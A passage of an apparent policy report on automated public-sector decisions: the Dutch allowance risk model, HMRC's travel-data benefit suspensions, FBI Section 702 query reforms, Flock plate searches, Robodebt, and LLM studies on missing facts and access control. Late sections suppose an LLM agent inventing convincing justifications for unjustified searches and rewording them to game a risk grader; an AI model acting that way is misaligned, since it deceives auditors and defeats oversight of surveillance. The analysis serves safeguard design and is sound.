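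Between 2014 and 2019, about 79,000 people went through a manual check after the risk classification model selected them. The Dutch Ministry of Finance's *Analyse risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen* compares them with everyone who received the allowances.

| Childcare allowance, 2015–2019 | People the model selected | All recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Had Dutch nationality | 79% | 96% |
| Average yearly income of the applicant | €14,948 | €38,485 |
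| Had a partner | 23% | 86% |
| Median age of citizen service number | 2 years | 28 years |
| Average number of children | 1.8 | 1.8 |

Lacking Dutch nationality was never enough by itself to get an application selected. The model weighed its indicators together, and the ministry said it could not isolate the effect of any one of them. Removing nationality might not have changed much, because the model also used the age of a person's citizen service number, which the administration had included to show how long someone had been in the country. Some indicators were more innocuous, such as whether the rent was divisible by ten, probably included because a round figure suggested that the applicant had not copied it from the contract.

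It is harder to tell whether these selections were errors than it was in Michigan. DutchNews reported in *Tax office singled out low income households for extra fraud checks* (2021) that the tax office defended using income by citing a "statistical link" between income and wrongful applications. The ministry added that people with low incomes receive the largest allowances and so risk the largest repayments. Even if mistakes are more common in a group, a score based on that pattern can be wrong about most of the people in it. The ministry's analysis covers who was selected but not how many of them had made a mistake. Even that count would be hard to interpret, because officials were still applying the "all or nothing" approach until late 2019. If the model was trained on their decisions, its scores may partly reflect whom they treated harshly.

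The clearer error came afterwards, when officials treated scores meant to rank applications for checking as evidence about people. They added the scores to the assessments of a team that screened reports of abuse, and used them to choose addresses for joint inspection projects and to decide whether to open their own inquiries after tips about terrorist financing. In July 2020 they were still using scores from the last run of 2019 for some of this work. The second parliamentary inquiry's report, the Dutch House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), concluded that sharing "unsubstantiated risk scores" had made the harm worse.

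This part of the affair applies fairly directly to data access. An LLM agent that reviews a request for someone's records may find a "high risk" label in the file. Unless the label comes with an explanation of what it measured and when, the agent has no good way to tell whether it reflects a finding of fraud or just a low income and a recent arrival.

### Travel records and child benefit

In 2025 the UK tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), stopped child benefit for thousands of families based on travel records. Recipients generally have to live in the UK, and HMRC had no reliable way to find those who had moved abroad without telling it. The records came from the Home Office, which held passenger information that airlines submit before departure. This information shows who planned to fly, but it can include passengers who cancelled at the last moment. The UK does not collect border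 control data on departures. The Home Office told HMRC that the records could be used to start an enquiry but not to establish where someone lived, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026).

In a 2024 pilot that HMRC considered a success, the Home Office compared a sample of 200,000 claimants with its flight data and returned those who seemed to have been away for at least 12 weeks. Experienced HMRC staff then checked payroll tax records for signs that each person was still working in the UK, and dropped the case if they found any. In the remaining cases, HMRC suspended payments and asked for evidence of residence. Of the 4,183 matched claimants HMRC investigated, 54% turned out to be ineligible. The travel match alone was wrong about the other 46%, whom the payroll check had removed or who later proved eligible.

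When the full rollout began in August 2025, HMRC moved the payroll check to the end of the process because the experienced staff were not available and it considered the check too complicated for the temporary staff who replaced them. The search for absences now went back five years instead of one. HMRC had not planned this change and noticed it only after the rollout had begun. People who had traveled to most European countries received a 14-page form with 73 questions.

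By October HMRC had suspended payments to 23,794 claimants. The outcomes, as of April 2026, were as follows.

| Outcome | Claimants | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed ineligible | 9,010 | 38% |
| Confirmed eligible | 8,829 | 37% |
| Removed after a payroll check | 5,327 | 22% |
| Still open | 628 | 3% |

In total, 14,156 people, or 59%, were either confirmed eligible or removed after a payroll check. Some of them may not have been eligible, because once complaints mounted, HMRC let people confirm their residence by telephone without documents, and the National Audit Office thought this had probably made it easier to pass. But HMRC did make mistakes. A mother in Belfast flew to Italy and came home through Dublin, crossing a land border without passport checks, and HMRC told her it had no record of her return, The Detail reported in *HMRC U-turn after families wrongly stripped of Child Benefit*.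 Another family never boarded their flight because their child had a seizure at the departure gate, according to The Detail's *'Disastrous' anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume*. Some claims were for children born after the supposed absence.

Most of these mistakes combined unsuitable data with a decision made too early. The flight records were adequate for choosing whom to ask, but HMRC stopped the money before asking. Staff made each suspension themselves, so this kind of failure does not require an AI agent, although one could have worked through the matches faster.

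When HMRC restarted the checks in March 2026, it gave people a month to answer before suspending their benefit, put the payroll check back at the start, added ferry and rail data, and opened only 50 cases a week. These changes mean some ineligible people receive benefit for another month or more. HMRC estimated that the first rollout, despite its flaws, would save £60 million.

The case also shows how a sound data-sharing decision can go out of date. A cross-government board had reviewed the pilot and recommended the wider exchange. It examined whether the sharing was necessary, legal and secure, but its remit did not cover what HMRC did with each match, and HMRC did not tell it that the payroll check would be removed. An AI agent in the board's position would have had an accurate account of the procedure, but HMRC was about to change it.

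### Whether a language model notices that facts are missing

*Learning When Not to Decide* (Afane, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models ask for a necessary fact when they lack it, as a careful official does. The Stanford University researchers worked with Colorado's labor department, which gave them the guidance it uses to train the officials who decide unemployment claims. They wrote 250 questions on Colorado law, most of them about whether a particular person qualified for benefits. Of these questions, 44% contained everything needed for an answer. For the other 56%, the researchers took complete cases and removed one to four facts on which the outcome depended, so that the right answer was "inconclusive".

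In one complete case, a worker was fired for using drugs on the job, and the facts satisfied five statutory requirements. Without the facts for one of those requirements, nobody could properly decide the case.

The researchers gave four systems the same statutes and official guidance, and used a standard prompt to ask for a "clear determination" in one paragraph. All four did well on complete cases, but when facts were missing they recognized the gap only 15% of the time on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most likely to declare the claimant ineligible, doing so in 68% of the incomplete cases, although none of them contained a disqualifying fact. GPT-5.2 did better when more facts were missing, and got 70% of cases right when four were missing.

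The prompt was partly at fault because the researchers had requested a determination without mentioning that the facts might be insufficient. They therefore tried a second prompt, telling the models to answer "inconclusive" when critical information was missing and to check each statutory requirement.

| System | Complete cases, standard prompt | Missing facts, standard prompt | Complete cases, cautious prompt | Missing facts, cautious prompt |
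|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 8% | 90% | 44% |
| Gemini 3 | 90% | 15% | 88% | 65% |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 30% | 68% | 90% |
| NotebookLM | 90% | 8% | not reported | not reported |

GPT-5.2 now identified most of the gaps but also left undecided some cases it could have decided. Gemini 3's accuracy on complete cases fell very little and Claude Sonnet 4.5's improved, but both still missed many gaps. The researchers also tried five more elaborate ways of prompting GPT-5.2, such as having several copies of the model debate the answer. When they added explicit instructions to look for gaps, accuracy on incomplete cases rose to 84–96%, but accuracy on complete cases fell to 50–74%.

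Their own method, SPEC (Structured Prompting for Evidence Checklists), divides the work among three models. After a search for the relevant passages of law and guidance, the first model lists the requirements without judging the case. The second compares each requirement with the stated facts, and either quotes the passage that satisfies it or marks it as unaddressed. The third reviews this work and can overturn it. The system decides only if the facts satisfy every requirement that affects the outcome. Otherwise it answers "inconclusive" and lists what is missing.

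SPEC, running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, was right in 89% of complete cases and 89% of incomplete ones. Separating the tasks improved its performance. Overall accuracy fell to 78% when one model did all three jobs, and the system caught only 70% of the gaps when the researchers merged the final review with the fact check.

These results are encouraging but limited. Afane and colleagues created the gaps by deleting facts, which suits a method that checks facts against a list. They did not test SPEC on real claims, where files contain conflicting accounts and vague statements, and newer models have since replaced the ones they used. However, incomplete files may be more common in practice than in the test. The paper cites a study in which Colorado adjudicators sought more facts in 87% of claims. If all of those claims needed more facts, a system with the average scores under the standard prompt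 would handle only about 25 claims in 100 correctly, compared with 89 for SPEC.

The study did not involve requests for access to records, so applying it to data sharing is an inference. That inference seems reasonable for explicit conditions, such as the address that US tax law required in each request. But the method depends on having a good list of what to check. Colorado had written down what its officials needed to know. With a loosely worded sharing agreement, an agent would have much less to check against, and with Robodebt's protocol it would have had the wrong list.

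### Phone permissions as a distant proxy

In *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?*, Groschupp, Lain and colleagues (2025) at ETH Zurich and Huawei studied actual access decisions, though not about government records. They asked 307 smartphone users in the United States and Britain whether they would let familiar apps use their camera, contacts, location and similar data. The users made 14,682 decisions on 111 different requests, and six language models then decided the same requests.

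The models agreed with the majority of users on 75% to 86% of requests, depending on the model. Agreement with individual users varied far more, and one user agreed with a model only 27% of the time. When the researchers gave two of the models a short statement of each user's preferences, average agreement rose by about three or four percentage points. Agreement rose greatly for some users but fell for others, often people whose choices contradicted what they had written.

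A few requests had a reasonably objective answer. All six models granted the six requests that an app needed to do something the user had just asked for. Of another six that were unnecessary or unrelated to the app's purpose, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 refused all six, but Grok 3 and DeepSeek-V3 granted three. The researchers thought plausible justifications had swayed some models, such as the idea that a booking app needs the user's location because it is a location-based service. The majority of users also wrongly granted two of these six requests.

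The study also measured wrongful grants and wrongful refusals separately. Without personal statements, GPT-4o granted access that the user would have refused in about 16% of decisions and refused access that the user would have granted in 17%. With the statements, wrongful grants fell to 10% and wrongful refusals rose to 19%. Letting the model grant access only when it assigned that answer a probability of 100%, and leaving uncertain cases to the user, eliminated wrongful grants in the study's data. The model then decided 64% of requests, and in 30% of those it refused something the user would have allowed.

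Phone permissions are a poor substitute for government records. A phone user can largely decide for herself whether to share her location with a game, but an official decides about other people's data, under a law that may forbid what most people would approve. Agreement with a majority is therefore a sensible measure for phones but a bad one for tax records. The models also already had information about the popular apps in the test, but they may have little about the terms of one agency's sharing agreement. The researchers assumed that apps would not try to deceive the model, and the users' choices had no consequences. The trade-off between wrongful release and wrongful refusal probably carries over, as does the finding that models given the same instructions differ in how easily a plausible reason changes their decisions.

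### One percent of 200,000 requests

An agency cannot estimate how much damage to expect from an error rate alone. A hypothetical LLM agent that handles 200,000 requests a year and wrongly approves 1% of them would make 2,000 wrongful releases.

If the errors are independent, so that one mistake makes no other more likely, the yearly number of wrongful releases will hardly vary. Its standard deviation is the square root of 200,000 × 0.01 × 0.99, or about 44, so in 95 years out of 100 the agency would see between roughly 1,910 and 2,090 wrongful releases. They would be scattered over all kinds of requests. A random sample of 500 decisions would contain about five, and fewer than 1% of such samples would contain none.

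Suppose instead that the requests come in 100 types of 2,000 each, and that the agent has a 1% chance of misreading the rule for any given type. If it misreads a rule, it wrongly approves every request of that type. The expected number of wrongful releases is still 2,000, but the possible outcomes are very different.

| Types misread | Probability | Wrongful releases |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0 |
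| One | 37% | 2,000 |
| Two or more | 26% | 4,000 or more |

Errors like these are correlated because the same cause produces all of them together. Real types also differ in size. If one type made up a quarter of the workload, a single misreading would release 50,000 records, much as one mistaken batch query at the FBI can affect everyone whose identifier is in the batch. Testing before launch is also less reassuring, because an agency that tried the agent on only half of the types would miss half of the misreadings, no matter how many examples of each type it used.

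A second check also helps less when both checkers tend to make the same errors. If a second checker independently missed 1% of the 2,000 wrongful approvals, only 20 would get through. A second copy of the same model with the same misreading could let through all 2,000. A different model might catch more, to the extent that it misreads different things.

Human officials also make correlated errors when they share a manual, as Michigan's quarterly averaging shows. Without a shared instruction, a hundred officials will probably misread a rule in more varied ways than a hundred copies of one model. But the model's correlated errors are easier to trace. Once someone finds one case, the agency can search for every other request of that type and correct the instruction once.

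That correction comes too late for wrongful releases. Michigan could refund penalties and HMRC could backdate payments, but an agency cannot take back an address once it has given it to another body. A requester who is wrongly refused knows about it and can supply the missing fact. This is another reason for an agent to lean toward refusal, except where delay is dangerous, as when a hospital needs a patient's history.

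A reluctant agent still creates work for staff. In the Colorado test, a cautious prompt lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy on complete cases by 17 percentage points. If such a prompt had the same effect on an access agent, another 34,000 out of 200,000 complete requests would end in a wrong answer or no answer, and somebody would have to deal with them. An agency that had introduced the agent because it was short of staff would be tempted to relax the prompt, just as HMRC moved its payroll check when the experienced staff were unavailable.

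## Justification: giving a reason before searching

A justification is a reason, based on specific facts, that the searcher records before looking up a particular person. Legal power to search a database is not such a reason, and neither is the accuracy of its data. A note that a phone number appeared in a suspected spy's contacts would qualify, but the word "investigation" alone would not, because it could describe any search.

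An explanation written after a search is weaker evidence than one written before it, because the searcher has seen the results and can choose whichever facts make the search look sensible. The searcher may also have forgotten the reason. According to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General, auditors often ask FBI staff about searches that are weeks or months old, and staff who wrote nothing down at the time may no longer remember why they ran them.

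The FBI's effort to make its staff justify searches under Section 702, the American foreign surveillance law, is the best-documented of its kind. A court, auditors and an inspector general followed it for years, and many of their findings are public.

### The three-part standard

The FBI's standard for searching Section 702 data had three requirements, and a search could fail any one of them.

| Requirement | What it demanded | A search that failed it |
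|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The searcher wants foreign intelligence | A user searched for spam in order to mark it as reviewed |
| Justification | Specific facts suggest that this search term will find some | A user mistyped a term, so the facts concerned a different one |
| Design | The search avoids retrieving other material unnecessarily | A user left out an approved limit, such as one restricting the search to certain case files |

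The rules were stricter for searches about a "US person", broadly an American citizen or permanent resident. Under Section 702, the government targeted only foreigners abroad, but it also collected the messages they exchanged with Americans. A search for an American's name or email address could therefore bring up private messages that the government had obtained without a warrant.

For several years auditors found no significant problems. Then, from about 2016, the Justice Department's National Security Division, which reviews the FBI's searches, found a growing number of improper ones and attributed many of them to "fundamental misunderstandings" of the standard. In 2018 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which approves the search rules each year, held that the FBI's procedures as practiced violated the statute and the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches. The CIA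 and the National Security Agency already required analysts to write down why they were searching for an American. The FBI did not, which made its searches harder to audit.

### One decision, thousands of improper searches

Many of the improper searches came from batch jobs, in which a user submitted a list of search terms under a single justification. For example, someone vetting a group of people might enter all their names to check for derogatory information. Vetting explains the interest in the group, but it is not a reason to expect foreign intelligence about each member. Because the standard applied to each term separately, one bad decision produced as many improper searches as there were names on the list.

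One batch job covered more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. Another covered people arrested in connection with the protests and unrest of summer 2020. The National Security Division found that batch jobs produced tens of thousands of improper searches between 2019 and 2021. An LLM agent could make the same kind of systematic error by misreading a rule.

The other main cause was a default setting. When staff searched several FBI databases together, the software included Section 702 data unless they opted out. The FBI chose this default so that staff would be less likely to miss a threat. As a result, some staff searched Section 702 data without intending to or knowing they had. Requiring a reason does little good if the person does not realize the search needs one.

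### The reforms

The FBI's first attempt to require reasons, in 2019, was weak. After searching for information about an American, staff had to enter a justification before they could see the results, but they could choose a ready-made one from a menu. In 2021 the court said it was "questionable how effectively" this process produced the statement of facts that the rules required.

More effective changes followed. In June and August 2021 the FBI reversed the default in its two main systems, so searches excluded Section 702 data unless the user chose to include it. That fall it replaced the menu with a blank field in which staff had to write the specific facts behind each search about an American. But staff still wrote the reason after running the search, and auditors found that some had used workarounds to read the results without entering one. The FBI fixed this in September 2023 by requiring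 the reason before the search would run.

From June 2021, batch jobs of 100 or more searches needed a lawyer's approval, and in September 2023 this requirement was extended to all batch jobs. From 2022, searches about politicians, journalists and certain other people also needed approval from the FBI's deputy director. The 2024 statute, the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act (RISAA), required advance approval for every search about an American, except in emergencies that threatened death or serious injury. It allowed supervisors to give this approval, but the FBI permitted only lawyers to do so.

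RISAA also required an audit of every such search, so the National Security Division began a weekly review of the previous week's searches. Before that, the division had examined only a fraction of all searches. A small internal audit office at the FBI reviewed them as well.

The FBI introduced escalating penalties for improper searches in June 2023. An employee who ran an improper search through negligence lost access to the data until they retrained. After a second incident within two years, a lawyer had to approve all of that employee's searches for two weeks to a year. A third led to a full review of whether the employee should have access at all. In July 2024 the FBI extended the procedures to people who approved improper searches. Few employees were penalized. Of more than 800 matters that the FBI had decided by November 2024, it found negligence in six. One of the six employees had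 labeled a search about an American as a search about a foreigner to see the results without writing a reason.

### What the Inspector General credited

In the year after RISAA became law, the National Security Division reviewed 9,089 searches that the FBI had labeled as concerning US persons and found 127 improper, a compliance rate of 98.6%. Only 68 of the 127 failed the three-part standard; 37 were typing errors, 13 left out limits or were otherwise too broad, and 18 lacked sufficient facts. Most of the other 59 met the standard but lacked a lawyer's advance approval. In October 2025, the DOJ Office of the Inspector General reported that widespread improper searching appeared to have ended.

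The share of reviewed searches that failed the standard fell from about 9.4% in 2021 to 3.1% in 2022 and under 1% in the year after RISAA. The report credited several reforms and found that reversing the default had a "major impact". After the FBI began requiring a lawyer's approval for all batch jobs, auditors found only two searches in those jobs that failed the standard. The report also concluded that written reasons had probably helped, by making staff think through the standard before searching and by giving auditors something to assess. It did not measure each reform's effect separately, because the FBI had introduced so many within a few years.

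The review also covered only a single year, too short to show that the improvement would last. The inspectors relied on the National Security Division's judgments rather than examining individual searches themselves. The 98.6% covers only searches that the FBI had labeled as concerning Americans. In samples of searches labeled as not concerning Americans, the division found 66 that did, about 0.6% of those it checked. One employee using outdated guidance had made 37 of them.

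A government fact sheet, *Section 702 by the Numbers* (2026), gives a later compliance rate of 98.9% but does not state the period it covers. That figure, too, includes only searches the FBI had identified as concerning US persons.

Advance approval is harder to evaluate because the FBI kept no record of requests that the deputy director refused. Paul Abbate, who held the post for most of the period, said he had declined several, while another witness recalled two or three. The inspectors recommended recording refusals, but the FBI replied that this would take resources without adding any privacy protection. Without such records, nobody can tell how often an approver refuses improper searches or legitimate ones. For the same reason, an agency that uses an LLM agent to approve searches should log the agent's refusals as well as its approvals.

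### How many searches there were

The number of searches about Americans fell even more sharply than the share that were improper. The counts run from December to November.

| Year to November | Reported searches about Americans | Main changes during the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 852,894 | None of the main later reforms |
| 2021 | 2,964,643 | Section 702 data excluded by default; lawyers approve large batch jobs |
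| 2022 | 119,383 | Deputy director approves the most sensitive searches |
| 2023 | 57,094 | Penalties; written reason before the search |
| 2024 | 5,518 | Approval and audit of every search about an American |
| 2025 | 7,413 | FBI turns off, then restores, an unlogged filter |

The widely quoted figure of "up to 3.4 million" searches in 2021 comes from an older method that counted every search. The FBI later stopped counting repeated searches for the same term, which lowered the 2021 figure to 2.96 million. Just Security's *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics*, an article by critics of the program, notes that the newer figures approximate the number of Americans searched for, not the number of searches. It reports about 200,000 searches for 2022 under the older method, compared with 119,383 in the table. Comparing 3.4 million with 5,518 overstates the decline, though the decline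 is very large under either method.

The 2021 figure was also unusual. Most of that year's increase came from a large number of batch jobs in one investigation into foreign hackers' attempts to compromise American infrastructure. Between 2020 and 2024, a fairer comparison, the number still fell by more than 99%.

The figure was 34% higher in 2025 than in 2024. The Record reported that the FBI's letter to Congress did not explain the increase. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence said the number had "slightly increased", according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

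### The filter that nobody logged

The figures for 2024 and 2025 are incomplete. In the FBI's main search system, a user viewing a foreign target's communications could use a filter to pick a name from a list of the target's contacts and read that person's messages. Some of the contacts were probably Americans. Picking a name had much the same effect as searching for it, but the FBI had not classified it as a search, so the software did not ask for a reason or for approval and kept no record that could be audited.

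The National Security Division learned of the filter in August 2024. Its lawyers had no access to the system and sometimes discovered such features by watching FBI staff use it. The division concluded that using the filter counted as a search, and the FBI turned it off in early 2025. Later that year the FBI restored a version that recorded each use and prompted users with the usual questions. The division thought most of the unrecorded searches would probably have met the standard, because each one narrowed a search that had already needed to meet it, but it could not check this without records.

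Similar tools may have remained in use. According to press reports cited by The American Prospect (2026), the surveillance court renewed the program for a year on March 17, 2026, but objected to tools that agencies had built to process messages. *FISA Section 702* (2026), a briefing from the Brennan Center, an advocacy group that wants a warrant requirement, says the FBI had reportedly used another filter without following RISAA's rules, and that the NSA and CIA had similar tools. This account relies on newspaper reports of a classified opinion. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, views the FBI's original filter more favorably and stresses that the system now records and restricts each use as if it were several separate searches.

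An LLM agent could easily recreate this problem. To answer one question, it might run a search, sort the results, filter them by person and open several messages, each through a different tool. If the agency logs only the tool named "search", it will miss some of the ways the agent finds people. Logging at the database, which every tool has to use, would be safer than relying on each tool's designer to recognize what counts as a search.

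### Whether oversight deters proper searches

Critics and defenders of the program draw opposite conclusions from the decline. Just Security argues that it proves little, because the true totals for 2024 and 2025 are unknown and none of the safeguards Congress had just enacted applied to the unlogged searches. It also argues that the Constitution requires a judge's approval however few searches there are. It adds that if the FBI runs only a few thousand a year, the old objection that warrants would overwhelm the courts is much weaker. A proposal to require warrants failed in the House by one vote in 2024.

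Several officials at the FBI and the National Security Division told the inspectors they worried that staff might be avoiding searches they ought to run and so missing threats. The officials blamed the paperwork, fear of discipline and "audit fatigue", the weariness of answering repeated questions from two sets of auditors. Some staff called the penalties "FISA jail". Many searches return nothing, so an analyst may decide that running one is not worth the trouble.

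The evidence for this deterrent effect is thin. Nobody had analyzed why the number fell, and none of the witnesses who ran searches said they were reluctant themselves, only that they had heard about reluctance from colleagues. One mid-sized field office had gone further than the rules by requiring written reasons and a lawyer's approval for all its Section 702 searches, including those about foreigners. Staff there said the lawyers could handle the work and that agents appreciated having a record to protect them. Much of the decline also happened because, after the default changed, staff stopped running searches they had never meant to run.

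Agents may still avoid some useful searches, particularly the most sensitive ones, where requests to the deputy director could wait for weeks or months. Just Security argues that a warrant requirement would ease the fear of discipline, because the court would simply refuse an agent with a weak case. But the requirement might not reduce the paperwork, since a warrant application also takes time to write.

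### The law in December 2026

Section 702 lapsed on June 12, 2026, but collection continued because transition rules keep existing court orders in force until they expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). The Brennan Center calculates that the March 2026 order allows collection until March 17, 2027. The repealed provisions still apply to that order and the court keeps its oversight role, so the rules on searches should remain binding for now. RISAA's requirement to audit every search was due to end by April 20, 2026, though the DOJ Office of the Inspector General had recommended continuing the audits.

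If Congress does nothing, the government will generally need an individual court order for each surveillance target once the current order expires, and will have to show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. In November, the Attorney General and the country's two most senior intelligence officials, including the head of the CIA, asked Congress to restore the law. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that two senior Democrats, Representative Jim Himes and Senator Mark Warner, were pushing to restore it before the new Congress took office. More than 25 civil society groups opposed adding the law to the annual defense bill and asked for a warrant requirement. As of early December, Congress had not restored the law.

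### License plates and reasons such as "idk"

American police use a much larger and looser system, supplied by the private company Flock Safety. Its cameras read the license plates of passing cars, and officers can search its database to trace a car's movements without a warrant. They must enter a reason for each search. TechSpot's *Records show police justified Flock license plate searches* (2026) reports that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained search logs in which officers had repeatedly typed "LMAO", "idk" or random letters. The entries date from about 2023 into 2026.

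In late 2025 Flock began steering officers toward a menu of preset reasons, and many chose "other". The FBI had moved from a menu to a blank field, with better results. The type of field probably matters less than whether anyone reads the entry. Evidently no one was reading the entries of an officer who was able to type "LMAO" for years. At the FBI, a lawyer had to approve the search and an auditor examined it later.

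Some officers used the network for personal purposes. *The Flock Backlash Catches Up to the Tech* (Lartey, 2026) reports that by August 2026 The Washington Post had found more than 50 cases of unauthorized searches, often by men looking up wives, girlfriends or former partners. *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (Ingraham, 2026) lists more than 100 incidents, but that count includes wrongful stops and other misconduct. Neither figure shows how often officers misuse the network, because both cover only cases that came to light, and people are seldom told that an officer searched for them.

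Flock then launched an auditing tool that alerts a police department to searches that look unusual for that department. *Flock camera abuse allegations mount after company rolls out audit tool* (Croft, 2026) reports that Savannah, Georgia, fired six police employees after the tool flagged possible misuse. An audit in Conyers, also in Georgia, led to the arrest of a dispatch supervisor accused of more than 30 personal searches between April and July. *Flock rolls out new police auditing and accountability controls following surveillance concerns* (Duffy, 2026) reports that Flock announced further controls on August 13. Missouri's governor went further and ordered police to state a "legitimate purpose" for each search and to audit their searches every month.

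The tool has an advantage over a written reason because a pattern of searches is harder to disguise. But if careless searching is normal in a department, a careless search will not look unusual. A single improper search may not stand out either.

### When an agent writes the reason

An LLM agent that runs searches could also write the reasons for them. It could write a specific, grammatical paragraph instead of "idk", and address all three parts of the FBI's standard even if no one had a good reason to search.

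A written reason is evidence that a search is justified only if people with good grounds are more likely to write a convincing one than people without them. Suppose 10% of proposed searches are unjustified, and people write a convincing reason for 95% of the justified searches but only 20% of the unjustified ones, because inventing facts is difficult and risky. Out of 1,000 proposed searches, 855 justified and 20 unjustified ones will then have convincing reasons. If a reviewer approves only those, about 2% of the approved searches will be unjustified.

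Now suppose that an agent writes a convincing reason for every search. The reviewer sees 1,000 convincing reasons, 100 of them for unjustified searches. That 10% share is the same as among all searches, so the reasons no longer help the reviewer tell which searches are unjustified. These numbers are invented, and a well-designed agent might refuse to write a reason when it found no supporting facts. But in the Colorado benefits test, models usually failed to notice missing facts unless they had explicit instructions, which suggests that an agency should not count on such refusals.

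Bad reasons also help auditors. A reason like "LMAO" is a good sign that someone should examine the search. If an agent tidied up such entries, the search logs would look better, but the worst searches would be harder to find.

Automation would also remove part of what made the FBI's written reasons work. The inspectors thought the reasons had helped partly because writing them made staff think about the standard. An analyst who clicks to accept an agent's paragraph may not think about the standard at all, as with the 2019 menu.

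The order of searching and giving a reason also matters, because a language model generates text from whatever is in its context. If an agent searches first and writes its reason second, the results can shape the reason, and the agent may present a fact it has just discovered as its grounds for searching. Software that blocks the search until it has stored a time-stamped reason would be a stronger safeguard than an instruction to write the reason first. The FBI adopted a similar solution in 2023 after some staff had found ways around the earlier rule.

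### When an agent grades the reason

The FBI has developed software called Query Assistant to assess proposed searches, and planned to launch it in August 2025. Users answer questions about a search's purpose, design and justification, and the software rates the risk of a violation as low, medium or high and displays the reasons for the rating. It can also compare the proposal with past searches that broke the rules. The FBI intended it as a training tool and had not decided how staff would use it. Its developers were exploring machine learning to help users write justifications that comply with the rules.

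Because the tool was still in development, the inspectors could not assess its effect. One witness doubted the accuracy of its scores and worried that users would rely on them too much, for example by abandoning a proper search because the tool rated it high-risk. Several witnesses thought that making the tool compulsory would further discourage searching.

A user who receives a high-risk score can rewrite the reason and try again. This helps if the new version adds a real fact that the user had left out. But the user could also keep changing the wording until the score improved, and an LLM agent could do this dozens of times a minute. The final score would then show mainly that the writer had learned which wording scores well. In the ETH Zurich study of phone permissions, plausible justifications seemed to sway some models, so a grader that judges only the text may give good scores too easily.

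### Checking the reason against the case file

The best reply to these objections is that a reason can count as evidence if the agent checks each stated fact against the case file, rather than judging how well the reason is written. If the reason says that a phone number belongs to the subject of an investigation, the agent can look for the document that connects them, quote the relevant passage, and reject the request if it finds none. This is close to the checklist method that worked well in the Colorado test.

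The FBI's errors give some support to this reply. Of the 127 improper searches, 37 involved typing errors, 12 left out a limit that a lawyer had approved, and 49 lacked a lawyer's approval. These 98 searches make up about three-quarters of the total, and software that compared each search with its approval form could have caught most of them without a language model. The software would have had to let emergency searches through, and it would have missed any typing error already on the form. FBI witnesses wanted the approval forms built into the search system, but the system was too old.

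A language model would be more useful for the 18 searches that lacked sufficient facts. In most of these, the FBI could not adequately connect the search term to a subject, or the subject to a foreign power. To find such a gap, a person has to read the file, which takes time. An agent could read the file before every search, including the searches about foreigners that auditors only sample. An audit may come months after the search.

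But the check is reliable only if the case file is accurate. If an agent also writes the case notes, it may later cite its own mistake as a source. A dishonest user can add a false note and then cite it. The checking agent could reduce both risks by accepting only documents that someone other than the requester had created, though this would block some legitimate searches early in an investigation.

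A true reason can also hide an improper motive. Police in San Jose, California, said that an officer had used the plate database to look for a woman who had accused his cousin of domestic violence, and had then told the cousin where she was. If the officer had cited her complaint as his reason, an agent might have found a record that matched it. To detect the motive, the agent would have needed to know that the suspect was the officer's cousin, which a case file would probably not mention.

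Checking patterns of use could help here, but only if the logs identify the person who asked for each search as well as the software that ran it. If a whole department searches through one agent and the log names only the agent, thirty searches by one infatuated employee will be hard to pick out from thousands of others.

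## Contestability: finding out, understanding and challenging

Contestability is an affected person's practical ability to learn of a decision, understand it, challenge it and have it corrected. The agency must notify the person of the decision and give reasons that let them see what might be wrong. The burden of proof must be fair, so that people do not lose just because the agency left them to find evidence it could have obtained itself. The remedy must bind the agency, preferably in every case of the same kind.

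A formal right of appeal does not guarantee any of this. Robodebt's recipients and the Dutch parents could both appeal, and some won, but the schemes continued for years.

### Letters and case files

Robodebt's first letters gave the income that an employer had reported and asked the recipient to confirm or correct it. They did not show how averaging would turn that figure into fortnightly earnings. Someone who saw that the total was right could therefore confirm it without realizing that this might produce a debt. In a 2017 investigation, the Commonwealth Ombudsman also criticized the letters for omitting a helpline number. The online system worked so badly that DHS had to bring in many temporary staff to handle enquiries, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report*.

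The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that departments explain on their websites, in plain language, how any automated decision-making works, and make the business rules and algorithms available to independent experts. A single page would have been enough to explain income averaging. An agency could publish an LLM agent's instructions too, but readers would learn less from them, because different models can decide the same request differently under the same instructions.

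The Dutch tax administration did not explain its decisions clearly to parents, and it sometimes stopped an allowance without warning and before investigating the parent. The first inquiry by the Dutch House of Representatives found that the administration handled objections slowly and that the reviewers were not independent of the officials who made the original decisions. Parents who went to court could face an incomplete case file. The inquiry found that officials had supplied information, including court files, with a particular legal or political outcome in mind, so some of it arrived late or not at all.

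An agency that used an LLM agent to decide access would also compile the file on that decision. A court would need at least the request, the agent's instructions, the documents it retrieved and the model version to reconstruct what happened. A person challenging the decision would have to know enough about LLM agents to notice if any of these were missing.

### Who has to prove what

The burden of proof determines who loses when evidence is missing, and under Robodebt that was the recipient. Joel Townsend, an administrative law specialist at Monash University, told LSJ that the system had effectively shifted the burden of proving whether a debt existed from the government to the people it paid. The original plan covered possible overpayments from 2010 to 2013, so a person who received a letter in late 2016 might have needed payslips from six years earlier. DHS could have asked employers for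 the records, but its 2014 proposal promoted the scheme as a way to spare third parties from having to provide them.

DHS also had reason to doubt its own figures. The Attorney-General's Department notes that in 2014 DHS compared debts calculated by averaging with debts its staff had calculated manually, and just over 95% differed. Some of the differences may have been small, and the figure does not show how many people owed nothing. But after that comparison, DHS had little basis for treating an average as correct until the recipient disproved it.

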